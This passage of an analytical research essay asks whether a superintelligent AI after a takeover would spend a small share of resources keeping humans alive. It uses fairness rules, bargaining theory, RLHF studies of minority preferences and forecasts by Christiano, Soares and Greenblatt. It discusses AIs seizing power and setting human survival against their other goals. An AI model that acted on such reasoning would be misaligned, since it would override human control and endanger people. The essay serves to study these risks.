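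Readers pointed out that Arnault does give to charity. One put his donations at about $100 million, roughly 0.06 percent of his $170 billion and far more than a few parts in 10 billion. A prediction that someone so rich would give a little to the less fortunate would therefore have been right. But he chose the causes, and the same money split equally among everyone on Earth would come to about a cent each. Arnault seems to have something like a relative concern for charity and no particular concern for any given stranger.

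Yudkowsky later explained that he was only answering people who think that AIs that care nothing about humans will still leave the Earth alone because the solar system is big. The comparison works against that view, because an AI that doesn't care about humans has no reason to give up even a small share of its resources for them. We can't tell from the comparison whether an AI will want to keep people alive, but he agrees that one that wanted to could easily do so. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone, which is a tiny part of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, though growing their food would take more.

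Humans also have a better claim on the AI than a random stranger has on Arnault, because there is only one humanity, it already exists, and the AI cannot avoid deciding what happens to it. A commenter responded by imagining a future AI with thousands of predecessors. It asks why it should give an Earth to humans and not to each earlier generation of machines, many of which contributed more to its existence. It also points out that humans set aside land for national parks mostly where they gave up little by doing so. Another reader replied that the Earth is probably no larger a share of the solar system's planetary mass than parks are of the Earth's land, so an AI with human habits might well leave us the planet.

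The most dangerous competing concerns may be other concerns about humans. An AI can use different resources to satisfy a small concern for whales and a small concern for people, but it can't leave the same people as they are and also alter them. If Anyone Builds It lists several ways in which a small wish for "free people getting what they want" could go wrong. The AI might grant every wish, including the first one for humanity's destruction. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s, or count all animals as people, nearly equally, and build a paradise for nematode worms. A billionth of resources would easily be enough for any of these, so the small amount needed doesn't favour the version people want.

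### How to tell the two kinds apart

An AI with a relative concern and one with an absolute concern behave alike while resources are small, as the first two rows of the galaxy table show. All training happens at that scale. An AI that always uses a little of its resources to avoid hurting people could have either kind of concern, and rewarding that behaviour wouldn't favour one over the other.

A test would have to increase the budget and the price together. Researchers could give an AI agent a task with a $1,000 budget and offer it a side cause that costs $1, then repeat the task with a $1 million budget and a $1,000 price, and again with a $1 billion budget and a $1 million price. An agent with a relative concern worth a thousandth of its budget would pay every time, while one with an absolute concern worth $50 would pay only the first time. Keeping the price at $1 would not distinguish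 the two agents, because both would always pay. Adding thousands of other worthy causes would show whether the agent still funded the first one when it had many others to fund.

The agent would need to spend real resources over a long task, since quick answers may exaggerate how much it cares. The commenter who proposed the fruit example also imagined an AI that chooses somewhat at random and favours whatever it values more. Asked once, it might sometimes choose to preserve the Earth. But a plan with many steps would give it many chances to switch to something it values more. With a 10 percent chance of switching at each step, it would complete a 50-step plan only about 0.5 percent of the time.

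How an AI makes decisions would also be evidence. The same commenter thought relative caring described many people well, and minds whose subagents bargain like members of a parliament, but fit poorly with a typical agent trained by reinforcement learning, which learns to earn rewards. If each subagent controlled its own budget, the one that cared about humans could spend a fixed fraction of the total, however large it became. What the rewards measured would also matter. The Go programs suggest that an AI trained to reach a goal may stop competing for resources once it is sure of success, while one trained to increase a total keeps competing.

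Even after a successful test, we would have to extrapolate a long way from its result. Going from a $1,000 budget to a $1 billion one is a millionfold increase, while going from a single star to a billion galaxies is an increase by a factor of 10²⁰. Yudkowsky warns against inferring that someone doesn't want to rule the universe when nobody has ever offered it to them. Similarly, if an AI has spent a thousandth of every budget on people but has never had to give up a galaxy for them, we can't safely infer that it would.

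## Merged agents that follow a fairness rule

When two linear values compete for the same resources, a weighted sum leaves the minor value with nothing because a gain to the main value can make up for any loss to the minor one. An AI that multiplied the two utilities would leave the minor value with something, because the product is zero if either utility is zero, however large the other one is.

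The economist John Nash proposed a rule of this kind for bargaining in 1950. It measures how much utility each party gains compared with what that party would get if the talks failed, then selects the agreement with the highest product of these gains. *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* describes the rule as a compromise between maximizing total utility and equalizing the parties' utilities that leans towards maximizing the total. Scott Garrabrant, who writes about the theory of rational agents, extended the idea to the different preferences within one mind. He called it "geometric rationality", after the geometric mean, an average that multiplies numbers instead of adding them. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* rebuilds his proposal from smaller parts.

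### How a product divides resources

In a weighted product, the weights are exponents. If h is the human-regarding utility and m is the main utility, an option scores

h^w × m^(1 − w).

Multiplying h by 0.01 instead would shrink every option's score by the same factor and leave the choice unchanged. With linear values, h is the share s and m is 1 − s. The logarithm of the score is then the same expression that earlier sections used for logarithmic values, so the best share is s = w. One preference among a million equal ones gets a millionth of the total, as in the hopeful version on the If Anyone Builds It site.

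Garrabrant's argument for the product starts from the difficulty of comparing one party's utility with another's. Suppose we may choose the scales freely. With w at 0.01, let the human-regarding scale reach 1 when humans have 1 percent of resources, and let the main scale reach 1 when the main value has 99 percent. The weighted sum is now

0.01 × s/0.01 + 0.99 × (1 − s)/0.99 = 1

for every s, so an agent that maximizes the total is indifferent between all divisions. An agent that wants the worse-off value to do as well as possible picks s = 0.01, where both values score 1. The division that maximizes the product is therefore best by both standards. This will impress only someone who has no other way to compare the two values, because we chose the scales to make the standards agree.

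A product also makes the human share independent of whether we count the AI's other values as one rival or many. Under the sum, humans got nothing against one rival with 99 percent of the weight and everything against 990 rivals with 0.1 percent each. Under the product, they get 1 percent in both cases. *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority* illustrates the same property with bets on a coin. Marge splits her $200 in proportion to her beliefs, with $130 on tails and $70 on heads, for a net bet of $60 on tails. Two other people with $200 between them and the same beliefs on average also bet a net $60 on tails if they follow her method. If all three instead put everything on the side they thought more likely, Marge would bet $200 on tails, while the other two people's bets would cancel out.

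Adding utilities requires choosing a unit for each scale, while multiplying them requires choosing a zero point. Under the product rule, multiplying the human-regarding scale by 1,000 raises every option's score by about 7 percent, so the ranking stays the same. But if that scale runs from 0.02 for extinction to 1 for full ownership, giving humans nothing scores about 0.962 and giving them 1 percent scores about 0.956, so they get nothing. On a scale that ends at 1, humans get a share only if extinction has a value below w.

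Nash's theory sets each party's zero at what it would get without an agreement. A concern for humans inside a single AI may have no such fallback, and if the main value would take everything without an agreement, Nash's rule gives humans nothing. The calculations below instead set the zero at extinction on the human-regarding scale and at owning nothing on the main scale. The mathematics does not require an AI to use these zeros.

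### Three rules and three options

If the AI can draw lots, it also matters whether it multiplies before or after taking expected values. It could multiply the two values' expected utilities, as Garrabrant proposes (called the chances rule here). Or it could multiply the two values' utilities for each possible result of the draw, then take the expected value of those products (the results rule). The table compares both rules with the weighted sum at w = 0.01.

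| Rule | Humans get nothing | Humans get 1 percent for certain | Humans get a 1 percent chance of everything | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.99 | 0.9802 | 0.9802 | nothing |
| Chances rule | 0 | about 0.946 | about 0.946 | the share or the chance |
| Results rule | 0 | about 0.946 | 0 | the share |

Under the weighted sum, the share and the chance tie, and both lose to giving humans nothing.

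Under the chances rule, "nothing" scores 0 because the human-regarding utility is 0. The sure share scores 0.01^0.01 × 0.99^0.99, or about 0.946. The lottery gives the two values the same expected utilities, 0.01 and 0.99, so it scores the same. An AI with this rule will therefore give humans either a share or a chance, but the rule ranks the two equally.

The lottery also fails under the results rule. If humans win, the main value gets nothing, and if they lose, they get nothing. The product is 0 either way, and so is its expected value. Of the three rules, this is the only one under which the AI strictly prefers the guaranteed share.

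The results rule belongs to a family that Fleurbaey defends. He scores an outcome by its "equal-equivalent", the level of utility that would be just as good as the outcome if every party had it, and ranks lotteries by the expected value of that level. The weighted product is an equal-equivalent because, if both values have a utility of e, the product is e^w × e^(1 − w) = e.

The two product rules also differ when nobody can divide the prize. The chances rule then gives humans a 1 percent chance of it. The results rule scores every option at zero, so it can't rank them. Dai's paperclip and staple AIs present the same problem, because at least one of them must end with a utility of zero.

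### Drawing again

The chances rule breaks the independence axiom, because an AI that follows it can prefer a lottery to every one of its prizes. A draw that gives humans a 1 percent chance of everything scores 0.946 beforehand, but handing everything to the winner afterward scores 0. An AI that applied the rule afresh after each draw would always want to draw again. Machina's mother avoids this loop by counting the toss she has already made. If the resources are divisible, the AI can leave the loop by cancelling the result and giving humans 1 percent of them. That share scores 0.946 whenever the AI considers it, so an AI that foresaw it would want to redraw would have a reason to divide the resources from the start.

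But dividing can be wasteful. Suppose an AI gives two values equal weight. It can toss a fair coin for an undamaged universe, which gives the winning value 1 and the other 0, or choose a sure split that gives each 0.4. Before the toss, the coin scores 0.5 and the split scores 0.4, so the AI tosses. After the toss, giving the winner everything scores 0, so the AI tosses again if it can and splits the universe if it has run out of time. The split gives each value 0.4, but each value's expected payoff would have been 0.5 if the AI had kept to the result of the first toss.

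Garrabrant accepts that his rule breaks independence and defends the result with a story about a married couple. Alice would rather live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston. Bob may get a job in California that he wants badly, and they put the chance of an offer at 80 percent. The numbers in the table are invented to fit the story, and a plain product is enough because Alice and Bob have equal weights.

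| Place | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Boston | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| California | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |

If California had never come up, they would choose Boston. With California possible, they need a plan for what to do if no offer arrives. Falling back on Atlanta gives Alice an expected 0.44 and Bob 0.82, for a product of about 0.361. Falling back on Boston gives them 0.40 and 0.86, for 0.344. So they plan on Atlanta. The offer will probably arrive, and Bob does so well if it does that Alice should have her way if it doesn't. Garrabrant thinks they should stick to this plan after they learn that there is no job.

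One reader objected that Alice and Bob could both do better if they moved to Boston when the job fell through and Bob compensated Alice. Garrabrant agreed that they should maximize the sum of their utilities if they could compensate each other at a fixed rate, but he assumed that they couldn't. This matters for an AI with two linear values, since resources are a very efficient form of compensation. Such an AI could run its industry to produce as much as possible, and would then need a fairness rule only to divide the output between the two values.

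### Turning down a draw that both values prefer

An AI that follows the results rule never has reason to redraw. The rule gives each outcome a single number and takes the expected value, so it satisfies all four axioms of expected utility theory. But it fails Harsanyi's other premise, unanimity about chances. Suppose the AI must choose between a fair coin flip for an undamaged universe and the wasteful split. It chooses the split because it scores the split at 0.4 and the coin at 0, even though the coin gives each value an expected 0.5.

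The AI would accept any amount of waste short of total destruction to avoid the coin. Because the coin scores 0, the AI would prefer even a split that left each value with a thousandth. With w at 0.01, it would rather destroy nearly everything and divide the remainder than give humans a 1 percent chance of an undamaged universe.

Fleurbaey defends the family with the all-knowing observer from his reply to Diamond. That observer would compare the split with one value having everything and the other nothing. An observer who cares about equality would prefer the split whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the AI should choose it without knowing how the coin will land. Each value's own chances don't show that the other must lose whenever it wins. Fleurbaey proves that no impartial ranking can respect everyone's chances, agree with such an observer and also prefer equal outcomes to unequal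 ones with the same total, and he would give up the respect for chances.

This is easier to accept at 0.4 against 0.5 than at a thousandth against 0.5. A person who turned down the coin in the second case would give up a great deal to avoid having a loser. Some people might accept that if the loser would be humanity, but it is hard to see why anyone would do the same to protect paperclips.

A further version takes the logarithm of the product before averaging over a lottery. It ranks guaranteed outcomes in the same order but treats risk differently. *A new counterexample to prioritarianism* (Ord 2015) shows that rules that give extra weight to benefits for the worse off sometimes recommend an act that increases inequality, lowers the total and makes everyone's prospects worse. Averaging logarithms can do this too. Suppose a coin flip gives each of two values a score of 1 on heads and 0.1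 on tails, for an expected score of 0.55 each. The alternative guarantees one value 0.5 and the other 0.4. With equal weights, an AI that averages logarithms takes the alternative, while one that follows the results rule takes the coin flip, which it rates at 0.55 against about 0.45.

### How an inconsistent agent loses money

The usual argument that a rational agent would abandon the chances rule is that other agents could exploit it. In a simple case from *On expected utility, part 2*, a person's preference between two tickets reverses if a coin lands heads. The person pays a dollar to swap tickets before the toss and, if the coin lands heads, another dollar to swap back. The same could happen to Alice and Bob. Suppose they initially plan to move to Boston if the job falls through. They pay a dollar to change the fallback to Atlanta, and when no offer arrives they pay another to change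 it back, which leaves them with their original plan and two dollars less.

A couple with foresight would not pay the first dollar. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives a version that works against agents who look ahead. In terms of the couple, it runs as follows:

1. Alice and Bob start with the plan they like best, which is California if possible and Atlanta otherwise.
2. They know that they will be able to switch to Boston if there is no offer. They also know that they would do so, because by then they would prefer Boston.
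3. Keeping the plan for free therefore amounts to California or Boston, which scores 0.344.
4. Someone offers to make Atlanta binding for a small fee. If the fee lowers each person's utility by 0.005, the binding plan scores about 0.355, so they pay.

They could have declined the offer and then not switched, which would have given them the same plan without the fee. For a merged AI, the equivalent of the fee might be the resources it spends on a device to stop itself from repeating a draw.

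*Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* reports a related result from bargaining theory. In 1981, the economist Roger Myerson showed that maximizing the sum is the only bargaining solution with a kind of "time independence" when the parties don't yet know which problem they will face. Alice and Bob's way of choosing a fallback lacks this property, because the result depends on whether they choose before or after they hear about the job.

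An AI that kept losing resources this way would have a reason to change its rule. If it switched to a weighted sum of linear values, its concern for humans would get nothing instead of a 1 percent share or a 1 percent chance.

### Keeping to the plan

Alice and Bob lose nothing if they do what they planned. Gustafsson's argument, like Hammond's, assumes that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still bring about. An agent that sticks to its plan rejects this assumption and avoids both the second dollar and the fee. Gustafsson argues that this solution has problems once we specify how the agent is supposed to keep its plan.

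One difficulty is deciding when the agent should start counting chances, which Epstein and Segal left open. Suppose a coin lands before either of two AIs makes its first choice. On heads the first AI controls the universe, and on tails the second does. Each AI can give everything to the value that won the toss or impose the wasteful split. If each counts chances from its own first choice, it ignores the chance that each value had in the toss, so both AIs choose the split. The two values then get 0.4 each, although a policy of giving everything to the winner would have given each an expected 0.5. The AIs could avoid this by counting from the beginning of time, but then they would need to know what chances people had before it was settled that those people would exist.

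An AI that keeps to the plan also upholds the lottery's result when that is worse for humans. If humans lose the draw, it leaves them with nothing, while an AI that weakly reconsiders might still give them their 1 percent.

### Counting hope as part of the outcome

Another reply, like Broome's, keeps independence by including fairness in the outcome. Fleurbaey discusses a version by the economists Deschamps and Gevers in which a life has two periods. A person first lives with a chance of the prize and later with the result. Suppose the value of a life is the average of the two. If Ann gets the prize outright, Bob's life is worth 0. If they toss a coin, the loser's life is worth 0.25, the average of a 0.5 chance and a result of 0. An agent that cares about the worst-off person therefore prefers the coin, and it remains an ordinary expected-utility maximizer that nobody can exploit.

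Under this approach, a later draw is better because people can hope for longer. Fleurbaey finds that sensible, whereas endless redrawing is absurd. The approach would suit people waiting for an AI to decide their fate, since they would at least be alive in the meantime. But a 1 percent chance gives them little hope, and they would lose even that if the AI never told them about the draw. If a value concerns only the number of paperclips, it involves no hopes for the approach to count.

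### Whether an AI would drop the rule

The exploitation argument requires someone, or some series of events, to present the agent with the right choices in the right order. An AI that controls nearly everything has few trading partners who could do this. Gustafsson could reply that the losses only reveal a fault in the preferences, which exists whether or not anyone exploits it. That may be right as a claim about rationality, but an AI that loses nothing in practice is under no pressure to change. The earlier doubts about coherence arguments also apply here.

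Garrabrant even thinks that selection may favour his approach. *Local Memes Against Geometric Rationality* appeals to Kelly betting, a method of choosing stakes that makes wealth grow as fast as possible over many bets. Suppose a coin multiplies the stake by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. Someone who stakes everything each time has an expected gain of 5 percent per toss, but after 100 tosses with 50 heads has about half a percent of the original money. Someone who stakes a quarter of their money each time has nearly twice the original after the same tosses. In the long run, Kelly bettors almost certainly end up with all the money. The post calls the case "far from sound". The case is also weaker than it seems, because an agent with a single goal and a logarithmic utility for wealth makes the same bets and satisfies the axioms, yet shares nothing with anyone.

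Some researchers describe present systems in terms that loosely resemble a product rule. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) models a trained network as a collection of subagents whose probabilities combine through a geometric mean. Such a network would multiply probabilities of outcomes rather than amounts of resources, which protects a minor value much less. Suppose the main subagent has 99 percent of the weight and gives a harmful action a probability of one half, while the subagent that cares about people gives it one in a million. The combined probability is still about 47 percent, and the second subagent could block the action only by giving it a probability of exactly zero.

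A better reason to expect a fairness rule to last is that an AI would judge any change by the rule it already has. Suppose an AI that follows the chances rule considers maximizing the weighted sum instead. Humans would then get nothing, so the change scores 0 under its present rule. Switching to the results rule scores 0.946, because that rule would secure the 1 percent share. The AI could therefore satisfy every axiom without taking anything from humans. It would have to accept unanimity about chances as well to arrive at a weighted sum of linear values, and the arguments about exploitation don't require that.

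In an AI with the results rule, both values would gain from a random draw whenever dividing resources is wasteful, so if they still acted as subagents, they might agree to suspend the rule in those cases. The subagent that cared about humans would have no reason to accept a weighted sum in general. But developers who retrained the AI to produce more would not need that subagent's consent, and they might see a rule that sacrificed output to keep every value above zero as a defect.

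## A language model trained on people who disagree

Developers already merge many people's preferences when they train a chatbot. Raters compare the model's replies, and training combines their choices into one system. The raters often disagree. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites two projects from 2022 that reported disagreement rates of 23 and 37 percent, even with trained raters. A view that few raters hold is then a minor value in the merged system, and anyone can count how often it appears in the chatbot's replies.

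### From comparisons to a reward

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works in four steps:

1. Developers start with a model that has learned from a large body of text and then from example replies.
2. The model produces two replies to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices.
3. They fit a reward, which is a number for each reply. If replies A and B have rewards a and b, the formula predicts that a share eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ) of raters will pick A. Equal rewards mean an even split, and a wider gap means more agreement.
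4. They adjust the model so that its replies earn more reward on average, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a strength, β, times a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It keeps the model from chasing errors in the reward.

If training works perfectly, the final model multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives this formula and notes that every answer keeps some probability if the starting model gave it any. For two answers, it becomes

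final odds = starting odds × (odds among raters)^(1/β).

The fitted reward depends on how many raters prefer each option, not on how strongly they prefer it. If nine raters barely prefer A and one cares intensely about B, the gap between the rewards for A and B is the same as if all ten cared equally. Harsanyi's sum, by contrast, depends on how much each party gains or loses.

### A 90-10 split

Suppose 90 percent of raters prefer answer A, 10 percent prefer answer B, and the starting model gives each answer half the time. The odds that a rater prefers A are 9 to 1.

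| Penalty strength | Final odds of A against B | Replies that give B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 10 percent |
| 0.5 | 81 to 1 | about 1.2 percent |
| 0.1 | about 3.5 billion to 1 | about one in 3.5 billion |

The raters are the same in every row. With no penalty, the model would always give A. Xiao and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the raters split 51 to 49.

B keeps some probability because the penalty lowers the score for always giving the same option. Suppose the reward is 2.20 for A and 0 for B, the gap that a 90-10 split produces. At a penalty strength of 1, always giving A scores 1.50, always giving B scores −0.69, and the 90-10 mixture scores 1.61. Training therefore favours a lottery between A and B over either one for certain, which the independence axiom forbids.

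But the penalty keeps the model close to its starting habits, whether or not those are fair to B. At a strength of 1, a model that started out giving B 1 percent of the time would end up giving it about 0.1 percent of the time, while one that started at 90 percent would end up with an even split. Xiao and colleagues regard this as a bias in the method, and call the extreme case, in which minority views practically disappear, "preference collapse". They replaced the penalty with a bonus for varied replies, which in theory makes the model match the raters exactly. In their tests, the match improved but was still far from exact, with the distance between the model's replies and the fitted preferences falling from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

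*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues more generally that when the penalty is weak, even a perfectly trained model concentrates on a few replies, so more accurate training would not bring the others back.

### What happens in trained models

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the model directly to raters' choices, without a separate reward model. In an early measurement of its effects, *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) tracked how strongly training favoured each group's chosen replies over the rejected ones in GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B. This margin grew for majority preferences, but for minority preferences it stayed negative and kept getting worse.

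In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions on which two groups of Americans had different majority answers, such as Democrats and Republicans, or college graduates and people with at most a high school education. For each pair of groups, they built eleven training sets, with one group's share of the example answers rising from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B on these sets in five ways. The first used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. The other four followed fine-tuning with DPO, GRPO (which samples several answers and reinforces the better ones), or both in either order.

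If 70 percent of the examples came from Democrats and a model sided with Democrats on 85 percent of questions, it amplified the imbalance by 15 points. On reworded versions of questions from the training, 44 of the 45 combinations of model, group pair and training route showed amplification on average. The highest possible average was 25 points. Fine-tuning alone produced 13 to 17 points, adding DPO produced 14 to 18, and DPO followed by GRPO produced 0 to 8. On questions that the training hadn't covered, the models still leaned towards the group with more examples, but nearly always less strongly than the training mix did.

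These scores count only a model's most likely answer, which can exaggerate amplification. A model that gave the Democratic answer 70 percent of the time on every question would be scored as if it always gave that answer. When the researchers used the full probabilities instead, amplification shrank on every route, especially after fine-tuning alone, but it didn't disappear.

A share of questions is also different from a chance on each question. After DPO and then GRPO on an even mix, the models' answers matched each group on roughly half of the questions, but on most questions the models put nearly all the probability on one answer. Their average confidence was above 0.9, on a scale where 0.9 means about 99 percent for the favoured of two options. A minority view in such a model almost completely determines the answers on some topics and hardly appears on others. With written-out reasoning,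 the split across questions also stayed close to the training mix, and confidence in each answer was near 1.

RLHF may play a smaller part in merging people's values than its name suggests. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning sets most of a model's values and that later preference training on widely used datasets changes them very little. Preference training did change them when the replies being compared were deliberately made to differ widely in values. How often a chatbot expresses a minority view may therefore depend more on who wrote the example replies than on who rated the comparisons.

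### Training for a set proportion

Researchers have also tried to guarantee minorities representation in the objective. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes alignment in proportion to the population, and traces the idea to voting rules that give every cohesive group of voters a share of committee seats in proportion to its size. A single reply is more like an election for one seat, so proportionality is possible only across a long series of replies.

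Another method, MaxMin-RLHF, estimates a separate reward for each group and maximizes the lowest. In principle a group's size then doesn't matter, but a small group provides little data for estimating its reward. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that on a task with film reviews, the minority's score under MaxMin-RLHF fell by about 12 percent when the minority shrank from 20 percent of the data to 1 percent. With a version that learned features shared between the groups, the score fell by less than 6 percent.

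Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, keep the ordinary reward and add a second penalty for departing from a target mix of views. Suppose the target for B is 10 percent and both penalties have a strength of 0.5. Their formula gives odds of 27 to 1 against B, so B appears in 3.6 percent of replies, compared with 1.2 percent without the second penalty. If developers then weaken the original penalty towards zero but not the new one, B falls to about 1 reply in 730 and no lower.

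In practice they apply the target across all prompts on a topic. They argue that users need views to appear in the right proportions overall, and gain little from a model that changes its stance each time someone repeats a question. A model could meet this target without randomness by answering A to nine related prompts and B to the tenth.

### A thousand replies and one outcome

If each reply has a 10 percent chance of being B, 1,000 independent replies will contain about 100 Bs, and about 95 percent of the time the number will be between 81 and 119. Over that many replies, a 10 percent chance gives B roughly a 10 percent share, but only if the replies are independent. If a single draw settled the answer for all 1,000, there would be a 90 percent chance that none of them was B. If the developer set the model to always give its most likely reply, B would never appear.

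Even a reliable share of replies may do little for people who hold the minority view. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users want A, 100 want B, and the model answers A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time without knowing who is asking. About 810 of the users who want A get it, but only about 10 of those who want B do. That satisfies about 820 users, while a model that always answered A would satisfy 900. A model that adapted to each user could satisfy everyone, which is why Dierking and colleagues are more concerned with whether a model can take a view when asked than with how often it takes that view unprompted.

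Humans facing a powerful AI would get only one outcome. If the AI kept them alive with a probability of 10 percent, there would be a 90 percent chance that they all died, with no second draw. About a tenth of groups would survive only if many separate AIs each controlled a different group of people and drew independently. A merged agent that decides for everyone at once makes only one draw.

### Fifty chances to switch

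The commenter who compared small concerns to apples thought that a weak tendency to preserve the Earth would disappear over a long plan, because the AI could switch at every step. The argument gives the probability of preserving the Earth in one choice as the exponential of how much the AI cares about that option, divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the options. A trained language model follows the same formula if it starts with equal probabilities for all options and the penalty strength is 1. The table shows how much the result of a 50-step plan depends on whether each step is a separate choice.

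| Chance of continuing at each step | Plan survives 50 independent steps | Plan survives if one choice settles all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1 time in a quadrillion | 50 percent |
| 0.9 | 0.5 percent | 90 percent |
| 0.99 | 61 percent | 99 percent |
| 0.999 | 95 percent | 99.9 percent |

The middle column assumes that an AI that has kept to its plan so far is no more likely to keep to it at the next step. That seems unlikely for a language model, because its earlier output becomes part of the input for its next step. If a plan begins with moving people to safety, the model is more likely to take further steps in that direction. If the chance of switching starts at 10 percent and halves after every step, the model has about an 81 percent chance of never switching.

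Runs may also differ. Suppose the AI always continues in half of them, and in the other half continues with a probability of 0.8 at each step. An observer who checked only the first step would measure a 0.9 probability of continuing. Yet about half of the plans would survive, which is 100 times what the observer would predict by treating the steps as independent.

The results on reasoning offer some further support for persistence, since a model that is almost certain of its answer at each step would rarely switch. But such certainty would also eliminate a 10 percent tendency at the first step. Liu and colleagues tested single survey questions, and they measured confidence after one fixed chain of reasoning, so their results don't tell us whether a model would reason its way to the same answer 50 times. The erosion argument is right that a quick answer can't predict the result of a long plan,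 but its figure of 0.5 percent depends on an assumption that probably fails. (It also treats every switch as final. An AI that drifted off a building project for one step in ten could come back to it, though not if the step it took had killed the people it was meant to protect.)

### From replies to weights

Under ideal conditions, someone who knew the starting model and the penalty strength could calculate the reward gap from the reply frequencies. Without that knowledge, different reward gaps could explain the same frequencies. For example, final odds of 81 to 1 could come from a 90-10 split with a penalty strength of 0.5 or from a 60-40 split with a penalty strength of about 0.09.

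Models with the same overall frequencies can also differ in which views they assign to each group. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that matches a whole population perfectly while reversing the views of both groups within it. For example, if one group favours A by 90 to 10 and an equally large group favours B by 90 to 10, a model that swapped the two groups' views would still give A half the time overall.

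Liu and colleagues found that models with a similar political balance differed in how easily a prompt could change their answers. They told versions of Llama-3.1-8B that sided about equally with Democrats and Republicans to disregard earlier instructions and give the answer of the party they sided with slightly less often. This changed 58 percent of the answers it could have changed in versions whose first stage of training had also been neutral, but only 7 percent in versions whose first stage had leaned Republican. Each figure comes from only two or three versions of the model.

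A view can disappear from a model's ordinary replies and still be easy to restore. Dierking and colleagues trained models to favour one side of a cultural divide, such as individualism over collectivism, until Llama-3.1 almost never chose the other side's answer when asked to. After a little further training, which only taught it to recognize which answer fitted which view, it did so over 90 percent of the time on new questions. Its unprompted answers mostly stayed the same.

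A more basic difficulty is that giving B instead of A takes little or nothing away from any other value, so we can't infer from the frequency of B how much an AI would give up for it, or whether its caring would be relative or absolute. The frequency of B also depends on the stakes. At a penalty strength of 1, a reward gap of 2.20 leaves B with 10 percent of replies, but if a larger decision made the gap 100 times as wide, the odds against B would be about 10⁹⁵ to 1. An agent that always picked the highest total would never choose B.

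How often a model expresses a concern can also understate the concern's eventual effect. A model might express concern for human survival in only 1 percent of its replies, but if a more capable successor kept that concern as a satiable value, a weight far below 1 percent could be enough to keep people alive every time.

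## What forecasters expect for humans after a takeover

Nobody can yet measure how much weight a future AI will put on human survival, so forecasters have to guess. They usually ask what would happen after a takeover, in which AIs that go badly against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. A forecast that humans have a 35 percent chance of surviving describes the forecaster's uncertainty about what the AI will want, not the odds in a lottery that the AI runs.

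Suppose training could produce any of 100 different AIs, and nobody can tell which. Thirty-five of them care enough about people to keep them alive. Humans then have a 35 percent chance of survival, although none of the 100 AIs acts at random. Now suppose training always produces the same AI, which draws a number from 1 to 100 and spares humans if the number is 35 or lower, so their chance of survival is again 35 percent.

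The two cases differ if developers can test the AI's values before the takeover. In the first case, where the AI is one of 100 possible AIs, a perfect test would raise the chance that it spares humans to 100 percent or lower it to zero, and developers could stop if the result was bad. In the second, where the AI decides by lottery, a perfect test would leave the chance at 35 percent. The cases also differ if ten copies of the AI each control a tenth of humanity. In the first case, the copies would either all spare their people or all kill them. In the second, if each copy drew its own number, they would spare 3.5 of the ten groups on average.

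The published forecasts concern the first kind of chance. Ryan Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research cover whether the AI will care about humans, how patient it will be, whether it will have rivals and how it will seize power. None of these questions is about a draw. In a later comment, he gave about a 35 percent chance that AIs will care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. That is the probability that the weight w is above a threshold, not an estimate of w. If the concern for humans is satiable and the main value is linear, an AI would spare everyone if w were just above the threshold and nobody if it were just below.

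Such numbers are also very rough, so the reasons behind them are more useful. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes a warning that people who estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe are "just giving you their gut feeling".

### Christiano and Soares on tiny amounts of kindness

In 2023, Paul Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent. He was arguing with Nate Soares, who thought that nearly all the ways an AI might care about weaker agents would still end with people dead. Soares wasn't sure his confidence in this was above 90 percent.

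Christiano used "kindness" to mean a willingness to spend resources on helping weak agents get what they want. He thought a tiny amount of it would be enough, because sparing humans would take so few resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on the environment, and even on respecting gods they doubt exist. Humans are the only example of an advanced mind, and Christiano estimated that they would spend more than a millionth of their resources on the wishes of weak agents. He also argued that an AI with many messy preferences would have many chances to end up with a little kindness, and that training would put little pressure against such a small concern.

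One objection is that every species thinks its own quirks are normal. Christiano agreed that this would undermine predicting that AIs will like art, since we would ask about art only because humans like it. But any species that built a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would be kind to it, even if the species wasn't kind itself. So he thought humans were a fair example to use as evidence, although only one.

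Soares accepted that humans would have a decent chance of a good future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on their preferences in precisely the right way, but he doubted that an AI would care about them in that way. He said he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could turn the fish into creatures that understood friendship. Even at that low price, the fish wouldn't get what they want now if he could buy something he values more with the money. He also asked whether an AI trying to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up.

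Christiano replied that people who want to help other creatures usually notice when the creatures hate the help, and try something else. An AI wouldn't need a complete theory of what humans would want on reflection to understand that they don't want to die. Another participant added that an AI worried about helping badly could leave people alone. Soares was more worried about a gradual process in which people agree to each step but reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start. By the end of the exchange, he had moved somewhat towards the view that an AI would keep people around and warp them, and put the chance of this at 1 in 1,000 or higher.

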